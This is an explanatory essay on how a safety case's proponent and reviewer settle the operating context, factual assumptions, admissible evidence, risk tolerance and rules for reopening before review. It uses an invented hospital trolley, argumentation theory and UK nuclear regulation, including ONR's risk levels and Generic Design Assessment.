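# Agreeing Assumptions and Acceptance Criteria Before a Safety Argument Is Reviewed

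## What must be settled before a safety argument can be judged

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The proponent, usually the company that builds or operates the system, puts the argument forward. The reviewer, usually a regulator, tests the argument and then accepts or rejects it. Safety cases are common in nuclear power, rail, defence and aerospace, and developers of the most capable AI models have recently begun to draft them.

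*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes an older approach, once the norm in Europe, in which regulators wrote detailed codes and operators claimed safety by complying with them. Two British accidents in 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham train collision, helped to change this. The operators had known about safety and had standards to follow, but they could not show that they had thought it through systematically. Later regulations shifted the responsibility to operators, who had to produce an adequate safety argument of their own.

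A code sets the criteria for success before anyone starts to argue, but the proponent of a safety case may end up choosing many of them while writing the argument. A reviewer can judge that argument only against what both sides already accept about what the system is, where people will use it, what counts as evidence, and how much risk is tolerable. Argumentation theorists call anything both parties accept before the argument begins a starting point, and they call the part of a discussion in which the parties fix their starting points the opening stage. They developed the idea for arguments in general, but it applies fairly well to safety reviews, with some difficulties.

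### A trolley in a hospital corridor

Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, expects a safety case to argue, in a "clear, comprehensive and defensible" way, that people can use a system with acceptable safety in a stated context. He asks only for acceptable safety because nobody can reach absolute safety, so the proponent has to convince the reviewer that the system is safe enough against some notion of tolerable risk. He ties the claim to a context because almost any system is dangerous if used in the wrong place or by the wrong people, and he illustrates this by inviting readers to try arguing that an ordinary house-brick is safe.

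An invented system will make this concrete. Suppose that a manufacturer has built a battery-powered trolley that drives itself along hospital corridors with clean linen, and that the hospital's safety board must decide whether to let it run. The manufacturer is the proponent and the board is the reviewer. The manufacturer sets out its case in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing arguments as diagrams that originated at York in the early 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community organisation, now maintains the definition. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the notation has six core elements. Goals are claims. Strategies explain how smaller claims support a larger one, and solutions point to evidence. Contexts, assumptions and justifications hang at the side and supply what a reader needs in order to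 interpret the rest. The trolley's diagram might hold the following:

- Top goal: the trolley is acceptably safe to carry linen on the ground floor of the hospital at night.
- Context: version 2 of the trolley; ground-floor corridors only; 10 pm to 6 am; a top speed of one metre per second.
- Strategy: argue over each identified hazard.
- Assumption: the list of hazards is complete.
- First sub-goal: the risk that the trolley strikes a person is acceptably low.
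- Assumption: the floor is dry.
- Solution: a report on 2,500 test runs in which the trolley met a dummy in its path and stopped every time.
- Second sub-goal: the risk that the trolley blocks an escape route is acceptably low.
- Solution: an inspection report on the bays where it parks.

The manufacturer puts everything it offers to prove in the goals and solutions. The context and assumption elements have no support, and the notation does not require any. SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", while a context limits the scope of the claim. Both apply to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches them, so a single statement that the floor is dry applies to every braking test below it, even if it is not repeated there.

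Leaving the context of a safety claim has a different effect from breaking one of its assumptions. If a porter sends the trolley upstairs to the children's ward, it has left its context, and the manufacturer has made no claim about what happens there. If a cleaner mops the ground-floor corridor, the trolley is still within its context, but the assumption that the floor is dry has failed, so the braking tests no longer support the claim that the trolley stops in time. SCSC warns authors against putting statements in the wrong place, such as entering as context the statement that a system has no common-mode failures (single causes that disable several parts at once). That is a substantial factual claim, and a reviewer who reads context as background could miss it. Authors can also draw the context so narrowly that the claim becomes useless, as in SCSC's example of a system that is "safe on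 Tuesdays".

The diagram also doesn't establish a third thing, the meaning of "acceptably safe". SCSC's worked example, a factory press, gives context elements for the design of the press, its operation and the plant, but leaves "acceptably safe" undefined at the top because the supporting argument is meant to give the phrase its meaning. This is convenient for drafting but awkward for the reviewer, because the trolley's maker argues over two hazards and "acceptably safe" then comes to mean that those two are under control. Kelly is more demanding. His outline of an argument for a new car braking system requires the author to supply overall risk criteria as context for the hazard argument, a definition of "normal operation", and a baseline for any claim that the new system is better than existing ones.

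### The four stages of a critical discussion

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began to develop in the 1970s, helps here. It centres on the critical discussion, an ideal procedure by which two parties could settle a difference of opinion on its merits. Real discussions fall short of this ideal, and theorists use it as a standard for analysing and criticising them.

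The procedure has four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties make their disagreement explicit: the manufacturer claims that the trolley is acceptably safe and the board doubts it. In the opening stage, they agree who will defend the claim, who will question it, what rules they will follow and which premises they share. In the argumentation stage, the manufacturer defends its claim hazard by hazard and the board criticises the defence. In the concluding stage, they determine the result. The opening stage comes second despite its name, and the philosopher Erik Krabbe (2006) observes in *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage* that this sometimes confuses even experts.

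Starting points are either material or procedural, and *Strategic Manoeuvring and the Selection of Starting Points in the Pragma-Dialectical Framework* (Forgács, 2014) assigns both to the opening stage. A material starting point is a premise, such as "the floor is dry". A procedural starting point is a rule, such as one about who must prove what or how to read a test result.

The braking tests show that a decision can depend on the rule for accepting evidence. Suppose the parties have agreed that the trolley is tolerable if it fails to stop in fewer than one in a thousand encounters with a person. The trolley has completed 2,500 runs without a failure. If the true failure rate were exactly one in a thousand and the runs were independent, the chance of that record would be 0.999 to the power 2,500, or about 8 per cent. A board that accepts a clean record whenever this chance is below 10 per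 cent will accept the trolley. A board that insists on 5 per cent will require 2,995 clean runs in total. Both boards have the same evidence and the same risk limit, and the test report gives them no basis for choosing between the two rules.

The parties have to respect the starting points they have agreed on. Forgács cites a rule of critical discussion under which neither party may falsely present a premise as an accepted starting point or deny one that is accepted.

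The theory relies on agreement because any justification can itself be challenged, an old problem that the philosopher Hans Albert named after Baron Münchhausen. The chain of justifications then runs in a circle, never ends, or stops at an arbitrary point. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2019), in *Argument schemes*, accept that a circular or endless chain cannot justify a claim, but deny that a stopping point must be arbitrary. If the chain ends at something both parties recognise, it has a practical basis in their considered agreement.

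Lumer (2006), in *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, finds this inadequate. Truth does not depend on whether anyone accepts it, so two parties can agree on a falsehood and then make a disastrous decision. He also thinks that Albert's puzzle depends on the mistaken idea that deduction from true premises is the only acceptable justification. Observation needs no prior premises, and induction from observations takes people beyond what they already knew. In his view, the parties should aim for a justified consensus, in which they share the conclusion and ideally the grounds for it. He is surprised that van Eemeren and Grootendorst once let the parties defend a premise by observing the facts together but later dropped this option from their rules.

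The objection has force in a safety review. A wet corridor is still wet if it is recorded as dry in the minutes, and a board that cares about patients will send someone to look at the floor. But observation does not replace agreement, since the two boards above observed the same 2,500 runs and still needed a rule for interpreting them. An agreed premise is one that the parties may use without further proof in this review. It may still be false, and some of the worst failures of safety cases begin when people assume that a premise is true because it was agreed.

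### When someone disputes a premise

Halfway through the review, a board member says she doubts the floor is dry. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's identification procedure, which van Eemeren and Garssen summarise, covers this situation. The parties compare the disputed proposition with those they accepted at the opening stage. If it is identical to one of them, nobody may question it in the current discussion. If it matches none of them, the proponent cannot simply rely on it. However, the parties may have agreed at the opening stage to allow sub-discussions, which let new information in by deciding whether to accept a new proposition as a starting point in the second instance.

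A premise is safe from challenge only if it is identical to a proposition already agreed. Suppose the board agreed at its first meeting that the floor is dry from 10 pm to 5 am, because the cleaners start at five, but the manufacturer's argument relies on a dry floor until six. The premise is then open to challenge, and the manufacturer must either win a sub-discussion about wet floors or end the trolley's shift an hour earlier.

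Suppose instead that the board had agreed to assume the floor would stay dry until six, and one of its members has since seen someone mopping it. Read strictly, the agreement stops the board from raising this until the discussion ends. That rule is sensible in a debate, where it keeps people from withdrawing their concessions, but it is a bad rule for a hospital. Before a safety review begins, the parties have to agree on when they may go back and change a starting point, which is called reopening.

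Besides agreeing on premises, the parties need to check the step from premises to conclusion, and Van Eemeren and Garssen describe procedures for doing so. If the arguer has spelled out the reasoning in full, the parties test whether it is logically valid. Most arguments leave something unsaid, in which case the parties identify the type of argument, ask whether both sides admit that type, and put the critical questions that belong to it. For example, the manufacturer may argue that the trolley will be safe here because the same model has run safely in another hospital. This is an argument from comparison, and its basic critical question is whether the two hospitals are really comparable. To defend the claim conclusively, the manufacturer must show both that the other trolley has a good record and that the hospitals are comparable, including their corridors. Van Eemeren and Garssen count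 the admissible types of argument among the starting points. European railway law is unusually explicit about these, listing the types of argument that a proponent may use to show that a risk is acceptable.

### Krabbe's list of tasks

Drawing on the writings of van Eemeren and Grootendorst, Krabbe lists seven tasks for the parties in the opening stage. The last three have two parts each.

The parties must agree (1) to discuss the matter at all, rather than draw lots or fight. In the trolley example, the hospital's director could skip the discussion and simply buy the trolley. The parties must agree (2) to hold a discussion that aims at rational conviction, rather than bargain. This means the board cannot offer to tolerate a higher failure rate in return for a lower price. The parties must also agree (3) on the overall rules of discussion, such as whether to use written submissions or a hearing,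 how many rounds of questions to allow, and who declares the matter closed.

The parties must also settle (4), who plays which role for each proposition. The manufacturer defends the claim that the trolley is acceptably safe, and the board needs only to doubt it. The roles can change from one proposition to the next. If the board asserts that visitors wander the corridors at midnight, it must defend that claim.

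Task (5a) is to choose the logic that will determine which conclusions follow from which premises, and (5b) is to choose a way of testing particular inferences. These choices affect, for example, whether a trolley with two tolerable hazards counts as tolerable overall. Small risks add up, and twenty hazards that are each just under the limit could together far exceed it, so the parties need to know whether they are judging hazards one at a time or together. SCSC adds that safety arguments are generally inductive, so even good premises make the conclusion only probable. The parties must therefore have some idea of how probable the conclusion needs to be and who will redo the calculations.

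Task (6a) is to decide which types of argument to admit and to what standard, and (6b) is to decide how to test a particular use of one. The board might admit braking tests with a clean record that passes the 5 per cent rule, admit comparisons with other hospitals only where the corridors are equally wide, and refuse arguments based on the maker's reputation. Task (7a) is to settle the basic premises, here that the floor is dry, that the list of hazards is complete and that the limit is one failure in a thousand. Task (7b) is to settle a procedure for testing premises that turn up later. The board could agree to accept any statement about who uses the corridor if four weeks of door records support it.

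Krabbe works through the list in a short comic dialogue between Shakespeare's Polonius and Ophelia. Polonius wants to argue that dolphins are astoundingly intelligent, but Ophelia makes him complete the opening stage first. During that stage she grants in passing that a species that uses proper names must be astoundingly intelligent, since she believes that only humans do so. She also accepts scientific journals as authorities. Polonius has just read in a journal that dolphins use proper names, so he has practically won the argument before it begins. Ophelia could not see the importance of her two concessions when she made them.

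A reviewer can concede a point that looks harmless without realising that it will matter later. The proponent can judge which concessions will matter because it knows the system better and often knows some of the test results. Forgács, following van Eemeren, considers it normal for each party to seek helpful concessions and a convenient burden of proof while staying within the bounds of reasonableness. He doubts that the rules of critical discussion regulate this behaviour well enough, and he proposes extra rules for selecting starting points.

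### Five kinds of starting point

For a safety review, the ten items are too finely divided in some places and too broad in others. Engineers seldom disagree about logic, while "basic premises" includes both the width of a corridor and the number of injuries a hospital will accept. Sorting the results by their role in a review gives five kinds.

| Kind of starting point | What the parties fix | For the trolley | Tasks on the list |
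|---|---|---|---|
| Operating context | The uses, users, environment and limits for which the proponent claims safety | Linen only, ground floor, 10 pm to 6 am, one metre per second | 7a |
| Factual assumptions | Statements about the world that the proponent may use without proof | The floor is dry; the list of hazards is complete | 7a, 7b |
| Admissible evidence and argument types | What counts as support, and how to test it | Braking runs under the 5 per cent rule; comparisons only with corridors of equal width | 5a to 6b |
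| Risk tolerance | The level of risk that the parties, or the law, treat as acceptable | Fewer than one failure to stop in a thousand encounters | 7a |
| Roles and rules for reopening | Who must prove what, and when a party may change an agreed point | The manufacturer proves safety; a sighting of a wet floor reopens the premise | 1 to 4, 7b |

The boundaries are not sharp. Part of the operating context belongs to the confrontation stage, because it determines which claim the parties disagree about. "No visitors at night" could be part of the context if the hospital locks the doors, or an assumption if the hospital only expects visitors to have gone home. In Krabbe's scheme, risk tolerance is a premise like any other, but it is a value judgement, so no test run can show it to be right. His list has no separate entry for a reopening rule, although the later part of his paper makes one necessary.

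In engineering, the preliminary safety case comes close to an opening stage. According to Kelly, the developer writes it before there is any detailed design, so it cannot contain test results. It states the scope, main hazards, safety requirements and applicable standards, along with the argument and evidence the developer plans to use. By submitting it, the developer can seek the regulator's early agreement on the approach, "even if only informally". Under the edition of British Defence Standard 00-55 that Kelly describes, two more versions follow: an interim safety case after the initial design and an operational one just before the system enters service.

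Kelly's evidence for starting early comes from a plant at Sellafield, the British nuclear site. The designers completed a firm proposal before giving it to the safety department, which found hazards that made a convincing safety case impossible. They redesigned the plant at great expense, again left the safety case until afterwards, and ran into different problems. Only the third redesign, which included the safety case in the design requirements, produced a plant whose safety they could argue. This is a single case that Kelly reports second-hand, and it concerns the timing of safety work more than agreement with a reviewer, but finding a problem late is just as expensive in either situation.

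According to SCSC, a proponent often cannot get confirmation that an interim conclusion is acceptable, and should aim instead for a "non-negative" response, meaning that the reviewer has so far seen no serious flaw. This is a weak starting point, because the board that raised no objection to the 5 per cent rule in March has not promised to apply it in September.

### Why the opening stage never quite ends

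Krabbe raises several difficulties about the opening stage. He recalls the Paris peace talks on Vietnam in 1968 and 1969, where the delegations debated the shape of the table for months. He points out that this was the opening of a negotiation, but the difficulty of getting started is much the same.

He calls the most obvious one the completion problem. At the opening stage nobody knows which arguments will come up later, so the parties cannot be sure they have agreed on enough premises, rules and procedures to begin. Three things make this worse. The list of possible premises is endless, and besides the dry floor it includes the lighting, the width of the beds that porters push past, the battery and the habits of night nurses. The parties may also disagree about a proposed starting point. Even when both are satisfied, something unforeseen can come up during the argument and send them back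 to the opening stage.

Disagreement about a starting point can lead to an infinite regress. Suppose the board and the manufacturer disagree over the 5 per cent rule and decide to settle the matter by a critical discussion. That discussion needs its own opening stage, in which they must agree on how to argue about statistical rules. If they disagree there too, they need a third discussion, and so on.

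Unforeseen doubts have a similar effect. Each time the board questions one of the manufacturer's premises, a new difference of opinion arises, which leads to a sub-discussion and, in principle, another opening stage. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst suggest that sub-discussions can use the same premises and rules as the main one. Krabbe is not convinced, because a premise may differ in kind from the claim it supports, as when a moral claim depends on a premise from applied mathematics. Likewise, whether a hospital should accept a certain risk to its patients from the trolley is partly an ethical question, while the reliability of a distance sensor is a matter of measurement, and rules made for one may not help with the other.

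The fixity problem is the reverse. Once the parties have agreed on every premise, every admissible kind of evidence and every test of an inference, it already seems determined whether an acceptable argument for the claim exists. Hardly anything is then left to settle in the argumentation stage, which is supposedly the most important. Ophelia's two concessions are a small example. If the manufacturer already holds the report on its 2,500 runs when the parties choose between 5 and 10 per cent, their choice of rule also decides the verdict.

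Krabbe's dialogue obscures the importance of timing. His model covers propositions that people put forward and accept or refuse, whereas a safety review also uses empirical results. If the parties fix the rule before the first test run, they have decided how they will interpret the results, but the trolley may still hit the dummy. Even a complete agreement then settles the outcome only in combination with facts that neither side controls, and having a fixed rule looks more like a merit. The problem stays serious for the parts of a safety case that rest on judgement, such as the claim that the list of hazards is complete, where no later measurement can produce an unexpected result.

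### Moving the work elsewhere

Krabbe's remedy is to stop treating the opening stage as the place for everything. He distributes the tasks over four locations.

He puts the decisions to discuss, to aim at rational conviction and to adopt a certain set of rules (tasks 1 to 3) outside the discussion. They can be made beforehand, and the theorist need not provide rules for making them. The hospital's purchasing policy could settle them by requiring a written safety case and a board review before the hospital buys any self-driving equipment. In regulated industries, the law often settles them.

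The parties still allocate roles, choose a logic and choose the admissible argument types (4, 5a and 6a) in the opening stage. Krabbe lets them decide how many of the remaining items to take up there.

Details of procedure (5b, 6b and 7b) can wait until they are needed during the argument. The parties then pause the argument to discuss its rules, in what Krabbe calls a metadialogue. For example, when the report on the braking runs arrives, the board may ask whether a dummy that stands still is a fair substitute for a patient with a drip stand. The parties settle how to test that kind of substitution, then return to the argument about braking. They can also use a metadialogue to decide the status of a proposed premise.

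Finally, new premises can enter during the argument, because the reviewer can concede more than it did at the start. For example, the board may know from its own experience that the fire doors close by themselves and concede the point without a formal step.

Krabbe acknowledges that the remedy does not solve every problem. The completion problem becomes milder, because the parties no longer try to complete the whole agenda at the outset and can repair omissions later. They still cannot know that they have agreed on enough, and a late repair may take a lot of work. He removes the regress within the opening stage by stipulating that the parties may not argue there. They may only make, accept and reject offers, in a simple form of negotiation that cannot contain another discussion. A regress remains possible in theory within the metadialogues, since these have to involve argument, but Krabbe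 tolerates it as an idealisation because real discussions are all finite. He holds that the fixity problem disappears, because more of the work now falls in the argumentation stage.

Two of these answers work less well in a safety review than in a philosophical discussion. Real discussions do end, but some end because money or patience has run out, and a board that approves the trolley out of exhaustion has not resolved its doubts. The stipulation about negotiation also brings back bargaining, which task (2) had excluded. If the parties may only offer and accept, the stronger one can insist on its own risk tolerance without giving reasons. This may explain part of the appeal of having a legislature or regulator set the tolerance for everyone in advance, because the parties then don't need to bargain over it and other people have had a chance to argue about it.

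Krabbe's advice to postpone a good deal of the agreement conflicts with the engineers' advice. Kelly, for example, wants the safety objectives written down before anyone commits to a design. Both positions are reasonable, and the five kinds of starting point suggest a compromise. The operating context, the risk tolerance and the admissible kinds of evidence are worth settling early because a design depends heavily on them. A manufacturer that learns in the last month that the board will count only tests with moving people has lost a year of work. Individual factual assumptions can wait, since they are easier to revise and nobody can list them all beforehand, provided that the parties agree at the outset who may reopen one and on what grounds. Otherwise the reviewer can keep changing what the argument must show, and the proponent can refuse to consider evidence against an assumption.

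### Silence, and too little common ground

Most agreement in real discussions is tacit. Pragma-dialecticians know this, and van Eemeren and Garssen allow for agreement that the parties have either made explicitly or "correctly presumed". Lumer, criticising the more rigorous school on which van Eemeren and Grootendorst drew, remarks that it would be absurd for people to reintroduce their whole vocabulary and common knowledge each time. SCSC likewise lets authors leave commonplace terms undefined when writer and reader both understand them.

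The parties may be wrong to presume that they agree. For example, the manufacturer takes "night" to mean 10 pm to 6 am, while the nurses take it to mean the time between the last medicine round and breakfast. Neither side notices the difference until the trolley meets the breakfast cart. The identification procedure is then of little use, because there is no record to compare the disputed premise with. The parties have to argue about what they agreed, which is harder than arguing about the floor.

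Sometimes the parties have no common ground. Forgács discusses Terri Schiavo, an American woman who fell into a coma and whose husband and parents disagreed about whether to keep her alive artificially. Their dispute depended on whether she was in a vegetative state or minimally conscious, and there was no consensus on what procedure could settle that question for any patient with a brain injury. Some philosophers, following a 1985 argument by Robert Fogelin, call this a deep disagreement, in which the parties share too little for argument to work and only other means of persuasion are left. The case lasted fifteen years and ended in a federal court. Forgács suggests that both sides could be accused of a fallacy because they kept repeating doubts endlessly. That seems harsh, since by his own account the medical evidence was inconclusive.

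A hospital board could be in the same position if its members held that no unattended machine should move among patients, however low the risk. The manufacturer could add test runs to its report for years without changing their minds. In pragma-dialectical theory, there is then no point in starting the argumentation stage, because the parties lack the shared premises and rules needed to resolve their disagreement. Someone, perhaps the hospital's director or a court, still has to decide about the trolley, and that decision will rest on authority rather than on the merits of the safety case.

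## Published risk limits for British nuclear reactors

In the 1980s, the barrister Sir Frank Layfield ran the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor that the Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the arm of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) that licensed reactors, already had a booklet of engineering and radiological principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear power reactors*, which anyone could buy for £3.80. But Layfield concluded in his 1987 report that the public had too little information to understand the basis on which the inspectorate regulated. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to individuals and society from nuclear power stations.

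HSE published its guidelines on tolerable risk in 1988, in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, and issued a revised version in 1992. The government had already approved Sizewell B, the reactor that prompted the guidelines, in 1987. The parties to the inquiry had therefore argued for two years about whether the reactor was safe enough before the regulator published its view of what that meant.

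### Three regions of risk

HSE preferred "tolerable" to "acceptable" because people can tolerate a risk without regarding it as negligible. They are willing to live with it in return for some benefit, but they trust that someone is controlling it and expect whoever creates it to keep reducing it. HSE therefore divided risk into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefit, barring exceptional circumstances. In the middle region, it is tolerable provided that the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonable. In the bottom region, it is broadly acceptable, and the regulator has little reason to ask for further reductions.

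HSE later extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over from the inspectorate in 2011, repeats the same boundaries in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The upper boundary is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The lower boundary is one in a million for both. These figures cover risk from all sources, including falls and electrocution as well as radiation.

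The legal duty is separate from the three regions. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Early Regulatory Engagement for Successful Site Remediation* (Maitland and Senior, 2013) sets out the courts' test. The operator compares the risk that a safety measure would remove with the money, time and trouble it would take. It may leave the measure out only if this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so a measure is still compulsory if the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the reduction.

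The duty applies in every region, so getting a reactor's risk below the upper boundary is not enough to satisfy it. The duty is legally binding but sets no numerical limit, and most of the published numerical limits have no legal force.

### The regulator's figures, with an invented reactor

ONR's inspectors use its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, revised January 2020) to help them judge safety cases. In July 2026 ONR issued a draft replacement for consultation, and it intends to publish the final version by the end of the year.

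Each numerical test in the principles has two values. The higher one, the basic safety level, marks the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk, and ONR expects installations to meet it. The 2014 edition calls the lower value the basic safety objective. In the draft, ONR renames it the regulatory focus level, below which inspectors should stop looking for improvements. The values that ONR (2026) proposes to change all concern radiation doses, so the accident figures below are the same in both editions, except that ONR has merged two targets for individual risk into one.

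Suppose that a company proposes a single reactor and estimates its accident risks as in the last column.

| Risk from radiation in accidents, per year | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective, or regulatory focus level | Invented reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the most exposed worker | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Death of the most exposed neighbour | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5,000,000 |
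| Accidents that kill 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

The neighbour's risk is below the lower value, so an inspector should check that the estimate is credible and then pursue it no further. The worker's risk and the risk of a large accident both lie in the tolerable region, where the company has to show that it can't reasonably do more. The two off-site results can fall in different regions because they measure different things. If a large accident had a one in twenty chance of killing any particular neighbour, a frequency of 1 in 250,000 would give that neighbour a risk of 1 in 5,000,000. ONR counts eventual deaths as well as immediate ones, so the hundred would include people who die of cancer decades later and far from the site.

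ONR's test for large accidents applies to the whole site. If the company built three identical reactors side by side, their combined frequency of large accidents would be 12 in a million, above the basic safety level of 10 in a million, although each reactor passes on its own. For doses to people on the site, ONR considers each accident separately. The trolley's reviewers had to decide for themselves whether to judge hazards one at a time or together. ONR publishes its answer for reactors, and it differs from measure to measure.

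ONR wants companies to use best estimates for these comparisons, because HSE derived its boundaries from actual industrial data. A company that tripled its estimate out of caution would also arrive at 12 in a million, and its reactor would seem unacceptable.

Suppose the company could add another emergency cooling system for £60 million, cutting the frequency of large accidents from four in a million a year to one in a million. Over a life of 60 years, the system would reduce the chance of a large accident by about 1.8 in 10,000. If both sides value the harm from such an accident, including the loss of land, at £100 billion, the expected saving is £18 million before discounting, less than a third of the system's cost.

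Whether the company must install the cooling system depends on what "grossly disproportionate" means. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the working interpretation is that a company at the basic safety level may refuse a measure only if the measure costs ten times its benefit, while at the basic safety objective a factor of one is enough. On a logarithmic scale, the reactor is about four-fifths of the way from the objective to the level, so if the factor rose in step it would be about six. The company would have to install the system under that factor but not under a simple comparison of cost and benefit, and ONR's published risk levels are the same in both cases.

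### Tests that the reviewer sets for itself

ONR wrote the principles for its own inspectors, and most are not legal requirements. It states that the risk framework has no legal status and that a licensee may use other measures of risk, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core. A licensee may also build its safety case in a different way. Inspectors should then consider the case on its merits, although they will want assurance that it achieves an equivalent level of safety, and ONR suggests discussing the method early.

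The reviewer has announced in advance which tests it will use, but the proponent can still argue for others, so most of the principles are not shared starting points in the opening stage. The law does fix some points for both sides. Condition 23 of the standard site licence requires an adequate safety case, the 1974 Act imposes the ALARP duty, and regulations limit the yearly radiation dose to 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 for members of the public.

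Licensees have less freedom to argue when a plant's risk exceeds the basic safety level. ONR recognises that some old plants exceed it because they were designed to earlier standards or have deteriorated. Such a plant may keep running only if the licensee can show that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term, and inspectors should then seek a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as possible. Otherwise ONR will consider shutting the plant or restricting its operation.

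Condition 15 of the licence also provides for reopening factual assumptions, by requiring licensees to review their safety cases at regular intervals. Under the draft principles, inspectors should expect these reviews to re-examine the original design assumptions, including by assessing how far climate change has altered the floods and storms the plant must survive.

ONR can also revise its own numbers, and both the values and their names have changed. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* describes how the 2006 edition renamed the "basic safety limit" a "level" and the criteria "targets". In 2026 ONR proposes to rename the targets "indicators" and the objectives "focus levels". Each new name makes the numbers sound less like rules, which suggests that people kept treating them as rules.

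Maitland and Senior, who both worked for ONR, saw something similar when American contractors took over the clean-up of Sellafield in 2008. The contractors had techniques that worked at home, but they struggled to turn them into safety cases as quickly as they had expected. One possible reason Maitland and Senior give is that a licensee might drop a technique without asking because it believed the regulator would reject it. They had heard of this only anecdotally, and as officials they had an interest in blaming perceptions rather than the regulator. Still, a proponent who guesses at the reviewer's criteria loses much of the benefit of having them published.

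### Generic Design Assessment

Since 2007 a reactor vendor has been able to have a design examined before anyone applies for a licence to build it at a particular site. This procedure, called Generic Design Assessment, is not required by law. It lets the vendor find out about serious objections before an operator has spent money on land and construction. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) tells inspectors to apply the same broad principles to these assessments as they would to a licensed site.

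When the first designs went through, the assessment had four steps:

1. The vendor and the regulators agreed on the scope and timetable, and the vendor prepared its submission.
2. Inspectors examined the main safety claims, looking for anything that would rule the design out in Britain.
3. They examined the arguments that connected the claims to the evidence.
4. They examined samples of the evidence in detail.

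A successful design received a Design Acceptance Confirmation from the nuclear regulator and a parallel statement from the Environment Agency. ONR has since reduced the procedure to three steps. The sequence resembles the preliminary, interim and operational safety cases that Kelly described, except that here the regulator gives a formal answer.

Because there is no site yet, the vendor has to assume site conditions, such as earthquake strength and temperature range. An operator who later chooses a real site must show that it fits within these assumptions, and the site must also pass tests of its own. One of these tests sets binding numerical limits, which is rare. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) explains how this test, ONR's semi-urban population criterion, works. The criterion divides the area within 30 kilometres of the reactor into rings and twelve slices, gives nearby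 residents more weight, and compares the totals with fixed densities of 5,000 people per square kilometre for any slice and 1,000 for the full circle. A site that exceeds either benchmark at any distance fails. The limits are clear, but the nuclear industry dislikes this test as well, so the complaints about ONR's numbers are not all about vagueness.

During the assessment, inspectors raise concerns as queries, observations or, if a shortfall could prevent acceptance, regulatory issues. The best-known issue concerned the UK EPR, a pressurised water reactor that the French companies EDF and Areva submitted in 2007. Computers ran both its normal controls and its protection systems, and the two exchanged a great deal of information. In 2009 the British inspectors raised a regulatory issue about this architecture. That November the British, French and Finnish regulators published a joint statement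 that the companies' original design did not keep the safety systems sufficiently independent of the control systems.

Independence matters because the risk estimates are calculated by multiplying failure probabilities. Suppose a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands and its backup once in 100. If nothing connects their failures, both will fail together once in a million demands, but if one software fault can disable both, the figure could be as bad as 1 in 10,000. The reactor might then appear to meet the published accident frequencies only because someone had wrongly multiplied the two probabilities. Both sides agreed that barriers should be independent but disagreed about whether these barriers were.

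EDF and Areva changed the design rather than argue that their architecture was equivalent to what the inspectors wanted. They added a backup safety system that did not use computers, restricted the signals that less important systems could send to the main protection system, and claimed less reliability for the computerised systems. The inspectors accepted the approach, closed the issue late in 2010, and carried the remaining details forward as smaller issues. ONR gave the design interim acceptance in December 2011 and full acceptance a year later.

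In another Generic Design Assessment dispute, Hitachi-GE, the vendor of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, proposed to keep spent fuel in a pool on the operating deck, as is standard in reactors of that type. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm limit on lifting at Sizewell B as relevant good practice, the regulators' term for established methods that control a risk proportionately. One of the alternatives they suggested required a ramp structure 230 metres long. This time ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. The inspectors' objection relied on a comparison with Sizewell B, and Fingleton, who describes the dispute, stresses that the two reactors were fundamentally different. However, he does not publish the evidence behind his case studies, because he wanted people to speak openly, and he gives the inspectors' reasoning only one sentence.

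### Unclear, too demanding, or both

Fingleton led the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the prime minister set up in 2025 to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. The taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. It said the sector had an excellent safety record but blamed regulation for much of the cost of building in Britain.

In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) noted that operators and regulators had trouble interpreting "reasonably practicable", which encouraged caution and discouraged debate. Fingleton adds that regulators will often say a proposal is not good enough but are reluctant to say what would be. Companies then add safety measures because they expect an argument with the regulator to cost more than the measure. He gives the example of extra air filters on the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor,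 which cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit of 1 millisievert, and if risk is proportional to dose, the filters reduced the most exposed neighbour's risk of death by about five in a billion a year.

A published risk limit still leaves the parties uncertain about how much evidence they need to show that a plant meets it. DESNZ's *Ways of Working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* reports that people in the industry told the department they find it hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough".

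The taskforce also thought that some of the numbers were too strict. Its main example is the basic safety objective for a neighbour's dose in normal operation, 0.02 millisieverts a year. HSE set broadly acceptable risk at one death in a million per year. Under the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk stays proportional to dose however small, the risk of death is 5 per cent per sievert. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.02 millisieverts. An average person in Britain receives over a hundred times as much each year from all sources. According to Fingleton, the International Commission on Radiological Protection cautions against using the model to add up deaths from very low doses.

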